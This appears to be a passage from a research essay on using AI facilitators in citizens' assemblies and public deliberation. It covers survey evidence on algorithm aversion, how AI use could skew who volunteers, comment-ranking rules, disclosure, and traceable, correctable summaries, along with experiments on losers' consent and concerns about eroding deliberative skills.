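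There are at least three separate questions: whether AI can do the task, whether doing it would improve democracy, and whether people would want to take part and expect the process to be good. The German survey addressed the third. An expert who thinks AI summarises well does not contradict a citizen who would rather not join a session where it does so. Five explanations could account for the remaining difference.

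### Judging the summary or being heard

An organiser has a thousand comments to condense, while someone who wrote one of them wants to know what happened to it. If this is the main reason for the disagreement, people should object most when AI summarises, highlights, maps or aggregates their comments, because these tasks affect how the rest of the group sees what they wrote, and object less when it looks something up.

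Research outside politics supports this. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combines more than 160 studies comparing people's preferences for AI and for humans. People preferred AI only if it seemed more capable than humans and the task didn't seem to need personal treatment. For instance, they liked AI forecasts of product sales but were reluctant to let AI diagnose skin cancer, even though it can match or beat people at diagnosing it. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives an example that fits deliberation well. A recruiter may see ranking CVs as impersonal work that AI does better, while the applicants see their applications as very personal.

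One weakness is that the researchers had coders, rather than the participants, judge how much personal treatment each task seemed to need. The idea is much older. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) list earlier suggestions that algorithms are dehumanising and cannot properly consider individuals or take in qualitative information, but note that no empirical evidence showed which of these drove people's reactions.

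In deliberation, the best support is from Finland's Citizens' Parliament, where people with the automated moderator were the least likely to feel heard. But people in the GUIDE chats, which had an AI facilitator, gave high ratings for feeling heard by their group, though they had agreed to join.

Fact-checking also fits this explanation less well than it seems to. A fact-checker responds directly to something a participant has said and may tell the whole group that it is wrong, which is likely to make that person feel unheard. The explanation therefore works only if the German respondents imagined reading fact-checks of other people's claims rather than their own.

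### Tasks that seem objective

People sometimes reject advice or decisions from an algorithm that they would accept from a person, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. When people prefer the algorithm, psychologists call it algorithm appreciation. Which one occurs depends partly on the task. In *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion*, Castelo, Lehmann and Bos (2019) found that people trust and rely on algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective. In *Let the Machine Decide*, Castelo and colleagues explain that consumers believe machines are capable of logic but not of emotion or intuition.

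This could explain the parity on fact-checking, since checking a fact seems to require less judgement than deciding which arguments are "key". It could also explain why experts would rank the tasks the other way round. People who work with LLMs know that they write fluently and sometimes make up facts. Someone who thinks of a computer as a calculator or a database would expect it to get facts right and be clumsy with language, as most software was until a few years ago. This is a guess, since the survey did not ask people what kind of AI they had in mind.

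Opinion aggregation doesn't fit this explanation well. Counting who supports what is about as objective as information processing gets, yet the Germans preferred humans to do it. This may be because the description said that the facilitator would "reflect collective decisions", which sounds less like counting. Wording can change how people respond to algorithms. Castelo and colleagues ran two Facebook advertisements for dating advice from an algorithm, and more people clicked on the one that presented objective, quantifiable data as the best way to choose a partner, according to Boston University's summary of the research. Wording could presumably also make a tally of opinions seem political rather than quantitative.

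Logg, Minson and Moore found in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019) that lay people often relied more on advice from an algorithm than from a person. The preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. That choice is closer to the one facing someone whose comment an AI is about to rewrite, so the weaker preference also gives some support to the idea that people care about being heard.

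Their study also gives reason to be careful with the word "expert". Professionals who regularly made forecasts relied on the algorithm less than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. In deliberation, the equivalent professionals are moderators, not AI researchers or political theorists. In the Finnish energy assembly, the moderators' opinion of ChatGPT fell much further than the participants' did. Professional moderators, if surveyed, might well agree with the public.

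### Distrust of AI in general

People may rate AI's work lower simply because they dislike AI. If so, the penalty would be similar for every task and larger among people with a low opinion of AI.

The German survey linked the penalty for AI facilitators to people's opinions of AI, including opinions about jobs and military escalation that have nothing to do with deliberation. The size of the penalty is also what we would expect if most of it had little to do with deliberation. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of consumer research covering about 76,000 people, found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The German penalty was about 0.23 standard deviations for expected quality and 0.15 for willingness to take part. The measures differ, so the match may be partly luck, but people seem to have disliked AI facilitators about as much as they dislike AI in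 shops and services.

General distrust of AI may also help explain the gap with experts. In the Pew survey, 63 per cent of American adults said they would never trust AI to make important decisions for them, while about half of the experts thought they eventually would.

General distrust can't explain why fact-checking escaped the penalty. Distrust also varied a good deal in the consumer research. People reacted worst to robots and less badly to AI assistants or "mere algorithms", and were more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business. General distrust may account for much of the average penalty, but the differences between tasks, if they are real, need another explanation.

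### Too little experience

Most people have never seen an AI facilitator, while many of the experts have built or tested one. If inexperience explains the difference, the penalty should shrink as people use these systems, and the public should gradually come to rank the tasks as experts do.

*Not all AI is created equal* finds that aversion to AI declined over two decades of experiments and came close to zero in the most recent years, especially when people were judging performance or competence. Participants in deliberation experiments also tend to become more comfortable with AI after using it.

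Inexperience could even explain the result for fact-checking. By February 2025, many Germans had probably asked a chatbot a factual question, but hardly any had seen one summarise a public consultation. If familiarity with this particular use explains the result, the penalty for AI fact-checking should be especially small among frequent AI users. Anyone could test this with the survey's published data.

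There is also a fair amount of evidence against the explanation. The German survey took place in one of those recent years and still found a penalty, which was hardly smaller among frequent AI users.

Experience can also make people less willing to use an algorithm, a reaction for which Dietvorst and colleagues popularised the term "algorithm aversion". According to the summary of this research in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion* (Antoniou, 2025), people often abandon an algorithm when they see it make a mistake, even if it makes no more mistakes than a human does. In the energy assembly, ChatGPT's ratings fell when its questions got worse and recovered when participants had more control. Participants seem to have learned how useful it was for each job rather than come to like it.

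### A misleading comparison

The public and the experts may disagree less than the survey suggests, partly because the "human moderators" it compared with AI may have been easy to outperform at fact-checking.

The 2024 experiment with political headlines suggests that people do not distrust human fact-checkers in general, at least in the United States, because human fact-checks helped participants and ChatGPT's did not. If the German respondents rated human fact-checking poorly, the more likely reason is that the survey assigned the task to the wrong people.

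The experts and the survey respondents were also comparing different things. Enríquez and colleagues defend using AI to find agreement in volumes of text "beyond what any human facilitator could feasibly process". The survey did not mention scale, and it offered a human who would do the same job. The Carnegie Endowment recommends combining AI analysis with human facilitation, but the survey did not include that option. A respondent could have agreed with both positions and still preferred the human moderators.

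Short descriptions may exaggerate the penalty too. *Not all AI is created equal* found that effects shrank as studies became more realistic. Antoniou told people that answers to five economic questions came from either human economists or AI chatbots, then asked them to judge whether the answers were correct. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans. People may rely less on the label when they have an actual answer to assess.

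A facilitator's message to people in a heated argument can affect their feelings in a way that an answer about economics does not. People rated such a message to two users lower when it was labeled as AI, even though the wording was the same. A fuller description would probably reduce this penalty for some tasks without removing it for all of them.

General distrust seems to be the best explanation, and the best documented, of why AI scored lower on average. The survey's wording is a serious possible explanation for the contrast between fact-checking and the information tasks, and we should rule it out before relying on deeper explanations. If the contrast remains when the wording is improved, the wish to be heard and the apparent objectivity of facts could each plausibly explain it, and both could easily contribute.

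### Whether caution about summaries is justified

The term "algorithm aversion" tends to imply a mistake. This is fair for forecasts, which turn out right or wrong, so someone who rejects the more accurate forecaster is worse off. But a summary of a thousand comments has no single correct version, so it is much harder to show that people are wrong to prefer a human writer.

Evidence on AI summaries partly supports the public's view. LLMs represent unusual opinions less well than common ones, and in the Finnish energy assembly ChatGPT dropped the questions that challenged the experts' main message. Enríquez and colleagues add that LLMs express values closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries, and so could misrepresent people with other backgrounds. The Carnegie Endowment's claim about preserving nuance therefore looks too generous.

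Participants can't easily guard against these errors, because they would have to read all the comments to find out what a summary leaves out. It is therefore reasonable to be wary of the process even if most of its summaries are good.

However, this is a reason to be wary of any unchecked summary, whether a person or an AI wrote it. No one has shown that human editors lose fewer unusual opinions when they have a thousand comments to read. Few respondents seem likely to have had these errors in mind, since the most common reason unwilling people gave was distrust or fear of AI. The public may also be too relaxed about fact-checking, where an AI without good documents can give wrong answers that sound confident.

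Experts have some reason not to rely on public ratings alone. Enríquez and colleagues point out that users may prefer simplification to nuance and agreement to productive disagreement, so a popular facilitator could be a bad one. But they also recommend that people validate what the AI writes, that the AI offer several options instead of one, and that participants be able to flag misrepresentation. These measures address the justified part of the public's caution, and an organiser could adopt them without first determining what causes the rest.

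### A study that could separate the explanations

Antoniou's experiment rests on a model that would be useful here. Suppose someone is judging a summary. They have a prior belief about how good summaries by AI or by humans usually are, and they form an impression of this one. The more precise each of these is, the more it counts:

expected quality = (*p* × prior belief + *q* × impression) / (*p* + *q*)

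Here *p* is the precision of the prior belief and *q* is the precision of the impression. If the person also dislikes AI regardless of its quality, we subtract a fixed amount for an AI summary.

For example, a participant thinks that human summaries usually deserve 7 out of 10 and AI summaries 5. They read one of each, and both look like an 8. If this impression counts as much as their prior belief, they estimate the human summary at 7.5 and the AI one at 6.5, a gap of 1 point. If they also see an audit of how many points each summary left out, and this makes their impression count nine times as much as their prior belief, the estimates become 7.9 and 7.7, and the gap falls to 0.2. If they also take half a point off the AI summary because they dislike AI, the gap is 1.5 without the audit and 0.7 with it. Good information removes most of the penalty that comes from beliefs about ability, but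 not the penalty that comes from dislike.

A study of deliberation could recruit members of the public, AI researchers and professional moderators, and pay enough to attract people who would normally refuse a session with AI. Participants would first rate descriptions of summarising, argument mapping and fact-checking. They would then discuss a local issue in writing and see examples of all three. So that each example could be labelled truthfully as AI or human work, the researchers would commission work from both. They would audit it and show participants examples that were equally accurate.

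The experiment would randomly vary whether the work came from AI, a moderator or a specialist, whether people saw the audit, and whether the work covered their own discussion or another group's. Everyone would rate the three tasks again at the end, and the explanations predict different results for these ratings.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| People want to be heard | The penalty is larger when the work covers people's own comments, for experts as well as the public |
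| Some tasks seem objective | The penalty is smaller for tasks that people rate as objective, whoever's comments the work covers |
| General distrust of AI | The penalty is similar for every task and persists after people see the audit |
| Lack of experience | The penalty falls after use, including among people who would normally refuse |
| Misleading comparison | AI fact-checking loses its parity when the human is a specialist, or the penalties shrink once people see the actual work |

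A lower penalty after people see the work could still support either of the last two explanations, because seeing it gives them both experience and a better idea of what the task involves. Adding a group that receives a full description but sees no examples would help to separate the two.

Finding enough experts would be the hardest part. Brauner and colleagues contacted about 450 researchers and got 119 usable responses. If each expert gave only one rating, a study would need roughly 600 of them to rule out a penalty for expected quality as large as the German one. Far fewer would be enough if each rated several tasks under both labels, as the Germans did.

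A cheaper first step would be to send the twelve German descriptions to a few hundred AI researchers, political theorists and moderators. This would test the so far untested assumption that experts rate AI lower for fact-checking than for summarising, although it could not distinguish between the five explanations.

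## Effects on who takes part, trust in the procedure and acceptance of the outcome

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue that deliberation loses legitimacy if certain groups stay away because AI makes them uncomfortable. The effect on an assembly depends on how many of them stay away and how the organiser responds.

### How an even invitation can produce an uneven assembly

Suppose a city invites 1,000 people to an assembly, and half of them are wary of AI. If humans run it, 47 per cent of each half volunteer. If AI runs it, 33 per cent of the wary half volunteer, but still 47 per cent of the rest. (The numbers are an illustration. Total interest falls from 47 to 40 per cent, as in the German survey, but the split between the two halves is invented.)

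| | Wary volunteers | Other volunteers | Wary share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-run assembly | 235 | 235 | 50% |
| AI-run assembly | 165 | 235 | 41% |

If the city drew 160 members from these volunteers by lot, about 66 would be wary of AI instead of 80. This would matter a lot in an assembly about AI. In one about school lunches, the 14 missing people might have held much the same views as everyone else. But if people who distrust AI also tend to distrust the city government, the assembly would also lose some of the city's critics.

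Balancing the assembly by age and education, the usual correction, would hardly help, because wary people of every age and level of education would be less likely to volunteer. Suppose 60 per cent of the older half of the population and 40 per cent of the younger half are wary. In the AI-run assembly, 51 per cent of the older volunteers and 32 per cent of the younger ones would be wary. An organiser who filled 80 seats from each age group would get 66 or 67 wary members, at most one more than without balancing. The assembly would have the right number of older people, but they would be less wary than older people in general.

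Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, ran a similar test with concern about climate change. They treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool of volunteers and used software to draw 250 panels of 40 people under each of four rules. They then measured how far each panel's mix of climate concern differed from the pool's. The table converts their results into the number of seats that would have to be reassigned for a panel to match the pool exactly.

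| Rule for choosing the panel | Seats out of place (of 40) |
|---|---|
| Random draw | 3.8 |
| Quotas for seven demographic characteristics | 3.8 |
| Demographic quotas plus political party | 3.6 |
| Demographic and party quotas plus climate concern | 1.4 |

Demographic quotas did no better than a random draw. Party quotas barely helped, even though party and climate concern were moderately correlated. Only a quota for climate concern itself made a large difference.

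Kalayci and colleagues compared each panel with the pool it came from, so most of the error was due to chance and varied in direction. A larger panel would reduce that error. When people who are wary of AI don't volunteer, the pool itself has too few of them, so every panel drawn from it will tend to have too few as well, and a larger panel would not correct this.

### Reserving seats for people who are wary of AI

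Organisers could correct this by asking volunteers for their views on AI on the registration form and reserving seats for both wary and other volunteers. The German nutrition assembly did this with attitudes to vegetarian and vegan food. In the illustration, the city would restore the even split by choosing 80 of the 165 wary volunteers and 80 of the 235 others. A wary volunteer would then have a 48 per cent chance of a seat, and any other volunteer a 34 per cent chance.

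Kalayci and colleagues tested this kind of quota in a simulation using climate concern, but a quota for attitudes to AI is only a proposal. The 165 wary people who volunteered probably hold milder views than the 70 whom AI put off, so the assembly could meet its quota without including anyone who strongly objects to AI. Separate quotas for slightly and very wary people would help only if some very wary people volunteer.

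The quota might also make the assembly seem more representative to people outside it. Kalayci and colleagues asked respondents which of two hypothetical candidates would better represent them in an assembly. Sharing a political party or level of climate concern with a candidate generally mattered more than sharing an age, region or level of education. People who are wary of AI may therefore not be reassured that the members match the population by age. But the study did not ask about attitudes to AI, and respondents judged individual candidates, not whole assemblies.

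Another possible remedy is to let people opt out of AI. If the city promised a human-run table to anyone who wanted one, some of the missing 70 might volunteer. But people wary of AI would then sit mostly with one another, and other participants would rarely hear from them. It might be better to have human moderators at every table and let individuals keep their comments out of the AI's summary. Staff would have to read those comments and add their points to the summary by hand, which is feasible for 50 comments but not for 5,000. No one seems to have tested either kind of opt-out in a deliberation.

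AI can also bring people in. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Weinberg (2026) lists captions, sign-language interpretation, translation and formats that let people contribute at any hour, but says the early evidence on such tools is mixed. These gains would not make up for the loss of wary people. If translation attracted 70 newcomers, none of them wary, the city would again have 470 volunteers, but the wary share would fall further, to 35 per cent.

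### What AI does on existing platforms

For people who do take part, legitimacy depends on how the procedure runs. In *AI in Deliberative Democracy*, Östling, Valtenbergs and Skolmeistere reviewed 27 online platforms that public institutions use for deliberation, drawing on the platforms' websites, published research and a short survey of the operators. Only 6 of the 12 operators who replied said that their platform used AI, although the reviewers had assumed that all the platforms did.

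The most common use of AI was automated reporting, on four platforms. Three used it to analyse text, three to translate, and none to check facts. The German respondents rated AI lower for summarising but not for fact-checking, so organisers were using it for work close to the task where it was rated lower. The review dates from around 2024, and more platforms probably use AI now.

Four operators also said how they thought AI affected deliberation. Three strongly agreed that it made deliberation more inclusive, although one of them was still planning its measures for inclusion. None supplied evidence. Only one thought AI made deliberation more balanced, and none thought it made it more transparent and accountable. On accountability, Go Vocal, a Belgian company, wrote that its current approach would probably do "rather the opposite" when AI turns several views into a new statement.

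These companies were somewhat more modest than one might expect of firms with a product to sell, which makes their doubts more credible than their praise. But these are the opinions of a handful of operators, and the survey did not include participants. Östling and colleagues conclude that there is little evidence of how AI affects who takes part and how the procedure runs. They did not examine its effect on outcomes, partly because they found no convincing evidence about it.

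### Whose comments come first

A platform influences a discussion even if it only decides which comments people see first. Some of the platforms in the review put the comments with the most support at the top, and Make.org favours those with the most positive sentiment.

Suppose 100 people discuss school lunches. Sixty want free lunches for everyone, 30 want only a subsidy for poorer families, and 10 want no public money spent. Everyone votes for all the comments on their own side, and the first page has room for ten comments. If the largest group has written at least ten, ranking by votes fills the page with that group's comments.

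*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) instead proposes a proportional ranking. A group that makes up 30 per cent of participants would get about 30 per cent of the top places, provided its members agree on enough comments. The first page would then have six comments from the largest group, three from the second and one from the third.

*Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere* (2025) uses a weaker rule called "justified representation". If a page has room for ten comments and at least a tenth of the participants all approve of the same comment, at least one of them must approve of something on the page. Eight comments from the largest group and one from each of the others would satisfy this rule, so the platform has more freedom to choose comments for other qualities, such as civility. In a test with comments about campus protests, the rule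 significantly improved representation without lowering other measures of quality.

A rule of this kind protects the ten people who oppose public spending, whom a ranking by votes would have hidden. But people can approve of a comment without feeling represented by it, for example if it shares their position but gives a reason they reject. In the ArgumentBot experiments by Vuk and colleagues, a wider range of arguments came with lower ratings of representativeness. An organiser who changes the ranking should therefore also ask participants whether they found their own view in the discussion.

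### Telling people about the AI

Disclosing the use of AI may reduce trust, although disclosure is often the first safeguard that people suggest and the EU's AI Act includes transparency obligations. According to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments in which people who disclosed that they had used AI lost some of others' trust. Other researchers found similar negative effects for news, while the effects in advertising were both positive and negative. Telling people already in a discussion that ArgumentBot was an AI made no significant difference.

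Researchers have tested disclosure of AI use more than most other remedies, but the results give organisers little reason to expect it to raise trust. The case for disclosure is that people can't object to something they don't know about, and those who find out later may doubt everything else the organiser told them. Waiting until the first meeting to tell participants, as the Finnish energy assembly did, probably keeps more wary people than mentioning it in the invitation would, but some may feel they should have known earlier.

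Focus groups have asked for more than a bare label when AI is used for something important. An organiser could write: "AI sorted the comments into eight themes. Two members of staff read every comment and corrected the themes. You can look up where yours went." People would then know what to check and who is responsible. This might also reduce the AI penalty, though that is a guess.

### Tracing, correcting and approving a summary

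Some summaries already link to the original comments. Go Vocal told Östling and colleagues that its summaries always refer back to users' own statements. A reader who doubts the sentence "Many parents are ashamed to apply" can open the comments and check whether they support it.

Links from a summary to its source comments reveal misquotation but not omission, since a comment the summary ignored has no link. In *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Wajdi Zaghouani proposes links in both directions, so that participants could also check what their own comment influenced. The system would look for wording similar to the comment, then run a "knockout" test, which removes the comment, generates the text again and measures what changes.

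The knockout test could easily discourage participants. If 400 people mention shame, removing one comment will not change the summary, so each person might learn that their comment had no influence, although together the 400 comments shaped the summary. Removing groups of similar comments would be fairer. Zaghouani has not tested the system, and he leaves open whether such links would increase or erode trust. He also warns that detailed links could make people less candid on sensitive subjects.

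Participants who find a mistake need a way to correct it. Weinberg wants organisers to return AI summaries to the groups that wrote the comments before decision-makers receive them. Zaghouani's version is more detailed. Participants could challenge any clause that misrepresented them, see two or three alternative wordings, and get an answer within about four hours. To protect small groups, he suggests allowing each person this many challenges per round:

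3 + 2 × (1 − the group's share of participants)

In his example, 12 of 200 participants argue for disability access, so each would get 4.88 challenges, or about five, while someone in a group of 100 would get four. The formula gives the minority only a slight advantage per person, and the larger group would still have about seven times as many challenges in total. This may not matter much if the smaller group needs only one good challenge, but it will matter if staff respond mainly to volume.

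There is more evidence for the right to correct than for the links. It comes from the Habermas Machine's critique rounds and the Finnish energy assembly. But the Habermas Machine study measured how people ranked the statements, not whether they trusted the procedure, and the Finnish assembly had no comparison group. People with more time and confidence are also likely to use the right to correct more often.

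Human sign-off is already common. Östling and colleagues describe platforms that use AI to sort proposals, and report that these let a person confirm the categories. How much this adds depends on what the person can check. An official who signs a summary of 1,000 comments without reading them takes responsibility for it but doesn't make it more accurate. Zaghouani proposes that a random group of participants review the text before everyone votes on it, and that 20 per cent of active participants be able to force a reconsideration. The 12 people in his example are only 6 per cent, so they would need 28 others to join them.

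He also outlines an experiment that could test several of these remedies at once. It would compare human facilitation, AI alone and AI with all the safeguards. Two more versions would omit either the links or the right to challenge, to show how much each contributes. He estimates that the experiment would need about 750 people and cost $11,000 to $15,000. This seems very good value, since public bodies would otherwise choose between these safeguards mostly by guesswork.

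### An experiment in which everyone lost

Losers' consent is hard to study in a real vote because researchers can't control who loses. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by showing every participant a simulated decision that went against them after each vote. The 181 participants were crowdworkers in the United States, with a mix of liberals, moderates and conservatives. They voted on three proposals: a minimum wage of 30 dollars an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign applicants.

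The researchers randomly chose about half the participants to first give a 45-minute spoken interview to an AI, which asked about their lives, work and views. They also randomly chose about half, whether interviewed or not, to later use a display of other people's experiences before seeing the decision.

The display showed each interviewee as a small figure, positioned by their likely support for the proposal and how relevant their experience was. Participants had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high support, and could hear the interviewees speak. On average, they opened four profiles and listened for six minutes.

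AI conducted the interviews, picked the excerpts, wrote short biographies and predicted how far each person would support each proposal. The predictions matched people's stated positions 82 per cent of the time. But AI did not write a statement for the group, and the recordings were of people's own voices.

The comparison group saw only the voting page and the decision page, which gave the majority's verdict and a brief justification. Neither page showed who had disagreed with them or why.

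The table shows how much the display changed people's answers, in standard deviations. The first column is for people who had not given an interview.

| Outcome | Effect without an interview | Effect after an interview |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | not reported separately |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Willingness to abide by the decision | 0.34 | not reported separately |
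| Feeling heard | 0.29 | not reported separately |

Willingness to abide by the decision is the closest of these measures to losers' consent. The effect on it was less than half as large as the effect on trust and only borderline significant. People could understand and trust the process better without being much more willing to accept the outcome.

The figure of 0.18 is the sum of two estimates from the researchers' model: the effect of the display (0.71) and the change in that effect for people who had given an interview (−0.53). It is imprecise because each of the four groups had fewer than 50 people. It still matters to organisers because real participants are more like the interviewees, who had put time and personal stories into the process. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted worse when the decision went against them.

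The interview itself made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations among those who did not see the display. This is some evidence that AI does not necessarily weaken people's sense of voice. However, the comparison was with no interview, so a human interviewer might have done better.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from hearing other people. The comparison group had so little information that almost any explanation might have helped. One of its members told the researchers, "If it gave me more with a percentage, I would have believed it more". A simple chart of the votes, which is easy to make, might have produced part of the effect. The researchers acknowledge that they could not separate the effects of the display's features, and nobody saw a version made by humans. The remedy has therefore succeeded in a test, but only in comparison with very little information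 and for decisions that had no consequences for the participants.

### Acceptance after a real discussion

In *Pluralistic Discussions, Graceful Losers?*, Billen and Bernhard-Rump studied 1,552 people who discussed a question for ten days and then voted on it. These people took part in the simulated German assembly in which AI recommended comments from the other side to some groups.

Winners accepted the decision more readily than losers, but the gap was smaller when people thought the discussion had included diverse views. The AI's recommendations tended to strengthen this impression, though the overall effects were modest.

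The AI might therefore help people on the losing side accept a decision by exposing them to more views. But the experiment did not randomly assign people's impressions of the discussion. Those who found it diverse may have been more open-minded to begin with, which could also have made them more willing to accept a decision they opposed.

Neither study shows whether people on the losing side find a decision easier to reject because AI helped to produce it. To find out, researchers would have to run the same process with either AI or human facilitators and compare how many of the losing participants accept the result.

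Whether people accept an outcome depends partly on what happens after the assembly ends. Weinberg proposes using AI and independent auditors to track what governments do with recommendations and to publish the results. This proposal is also untested. After the nutrition assembly, such a record might have embarrassed some politicians into action, but it probably would not have made participants happier with the outcome.

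### Trust in a vote that didn't count

Fulay and colleagues' participants gave higher ratings to a process in which their votes had no effect. The researchers had fixed each result in advance and chose which profiles people saw so that the average support matched it. Supporters and opponents of a higher minimum wage each saw a crowd that mostly disagreed with them.

One participant suspected that the percentages "were not real", but was reassured by hearing their own recording in the display. The participant was right about the percentages, although the recordings were real. Using false percentages was reasonable in an experiment about losing, but a dishonest organiser could use the same kind of display to win approval for almost any decision.

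High ratings do not prove that a procedure is sound, a concern Cohen and Kugelberg also raised about the Habermas Machine. A sound procedure can also get low ratings. This may have happened at the Finnish Citizens' Parliament, where participants rated the automated moderator as the least even-handed even though it gave them equal speaking time.

Ratings matter even to someone who cares only about normative legitimacy, because a citizens' assembly usually has no power except the influence that comes from people taking it seriously. If half the public dismisses an accurate summary because AI wrote it, the summary will do little good. Ratings can also reveal faults that the designers missed, as when participants in the energy assembly complained that the AI's questions were too general. It therefore makes sense both to audit what the AI did and to survey what people thought of it.

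### Whether AI would leave people less able to deliberate

Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deliberative Muscles & AI* that a procedure could be accurate and popular and still do harm. They wrote the paper for DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes citizens' assemblies. They believe assemblies exist partly to give people practice in deliberating, and they list seven "muscles" that weaken without use: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

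One way to decide which uses of AI are harmful is to apply the scientist David Krakauer's distinction between complementary and competitive tools. A tool is complementary if people keep the skill when the tool is gone, as people who train with an abacus can still do arithmetic without one. It is competitive if the skill declines. An AI that asks participants what they value before a discussion would be complementary, while one that guesses their position from their age and income would be competitive.

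They divide automation into three classes:

- **Almost free:** transcription, translation, captions and scheduling, which take no useful practice away from participants
- **Sometimes worth the cost:** a first summary or a filtered list of questions, which participants can then examine and change
- **Self-defeating:** having AI make sense of the discussion, facilitate it, or take the place of meeting another person

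On this view, it is a mistake to present an LLM's summary of the transcripts to participants as "what you said". Practitioners compare the result to a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own work. The same summary would be acceptable as a draft for the group to revise. Likewise, a fact-checker would give people practice in reasoning if it showed them the evidence instead of only announcing verdicts.

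The distinction is useful but hard to apply by looking at the type of task. Chwalisz and colleagues list filtering participants' questions for experts as a complementary use. But when ChatGPT did this in the Finnish energy assembly, it dropped the most critical questions, which deprived participants of practice in asking them. Whether people can see and change what the AI has removed seems to matter most.

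There are other objections. Human staff also take work away from participants. If moderators write the summary, participants get no more practice than if AI writes it, so the argument supports participants doing the work themselves more than it supports humans over AI. Assemblies are also too small to train a whole population. Chwalisz and colleagues count over 1,000 deliberative processes worldwide. If each had 160 members, they would have trained about 160,000 people. An AI-supported discussion that gives each person half as much practice, but reaches 100 times as many people, might do more for a country's ability to deliberate. (The comparison is hypothetical, and no one knows how much practice either format provides.)

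The paper mostly reasons about likely effects, because few of these tools have been tested in the way Krakauer's distinction requires. It acknowledges that the evidence that AI weakens critical thinking is plausible but not fully established. It also accepts that a tool can replace one skill and make room for another, as calculators did. It leaves open what to do when AI produces a better recommendation that participants understand but could not have written.

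One of the four authors, Jorim Theuns, is the chief executive and co-founder of Dembrane, a civic technology company. This gives him an interest in persuading organisers that some AI tools strengthen deliberation, although it hardly explains the warnings that take up much of the paper. DemocracyNext also has an interest in showing that assemblies are valuable. Researchers could best address both concerns by running similar assemblies with and without an AI tool, then comparing how well the members of each discuss a new question without AI.

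### Whether public bodies can manage the tools

Weinberg argues that the tools for large-scale deliberation already exist, but that parliaments, local governments and other public bodies lack the staff, procurement rules, audit capacity and legal frameworks to govern them.

He describes how this goes wrong when an institution with few technical staff writes a loose specification and the vendor interprets it generously. The contract includes accountability terms that nobody can enforce, and the institution waives or neglects its right to audit the software. A private company then decides, without a democratic mandate, which comments people see and how to describe their disagreements. International norms exist for monitoring election technology, but there is no established standard for AI in deliberation.

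Östling and colleagues' review gives this some support. Four platforms said people could audit and explain their AI, but only one, Your Priorities, had published a detailed account of how its main components worked. A town council with no AI specialist would struggle to judge the other three.

Weinberg's claim that the problem has no technical solution is less convincing. He writes early in the article that AI can combine thousands of contributions while preserving minority positions, but later writes that automated summaries tend to lose uncommon views and exaggerate agreement. If the second claim is right, and the evidence on LLM summaries mostly supports it, better software is part of the solution. Better procurement would still help, because an institution can test the summaries before buying the software and reject a bad product.

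A city that waits for institutions to catch up before using AI may be unable to read most of the comments it receives. Weinberg's proposed international certification scheme could take years, but a city could adopt his other remedies sooner. It could return a draft summary to participants in its next consultation and include a right to audit in its next contract, though it would need to hire someone who can carry out the audit.

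His most specific proposal is an independent test for every AI tool that summarises public comments. Public bodies could use a tool only if it protected dissenting and uncommon views about as well as human summarisers do. The standard is sensible because it doesn't demand perfection, but to apply it, someone would first have to give professional editors the same thousand comments as the AI and count whose views each left out.
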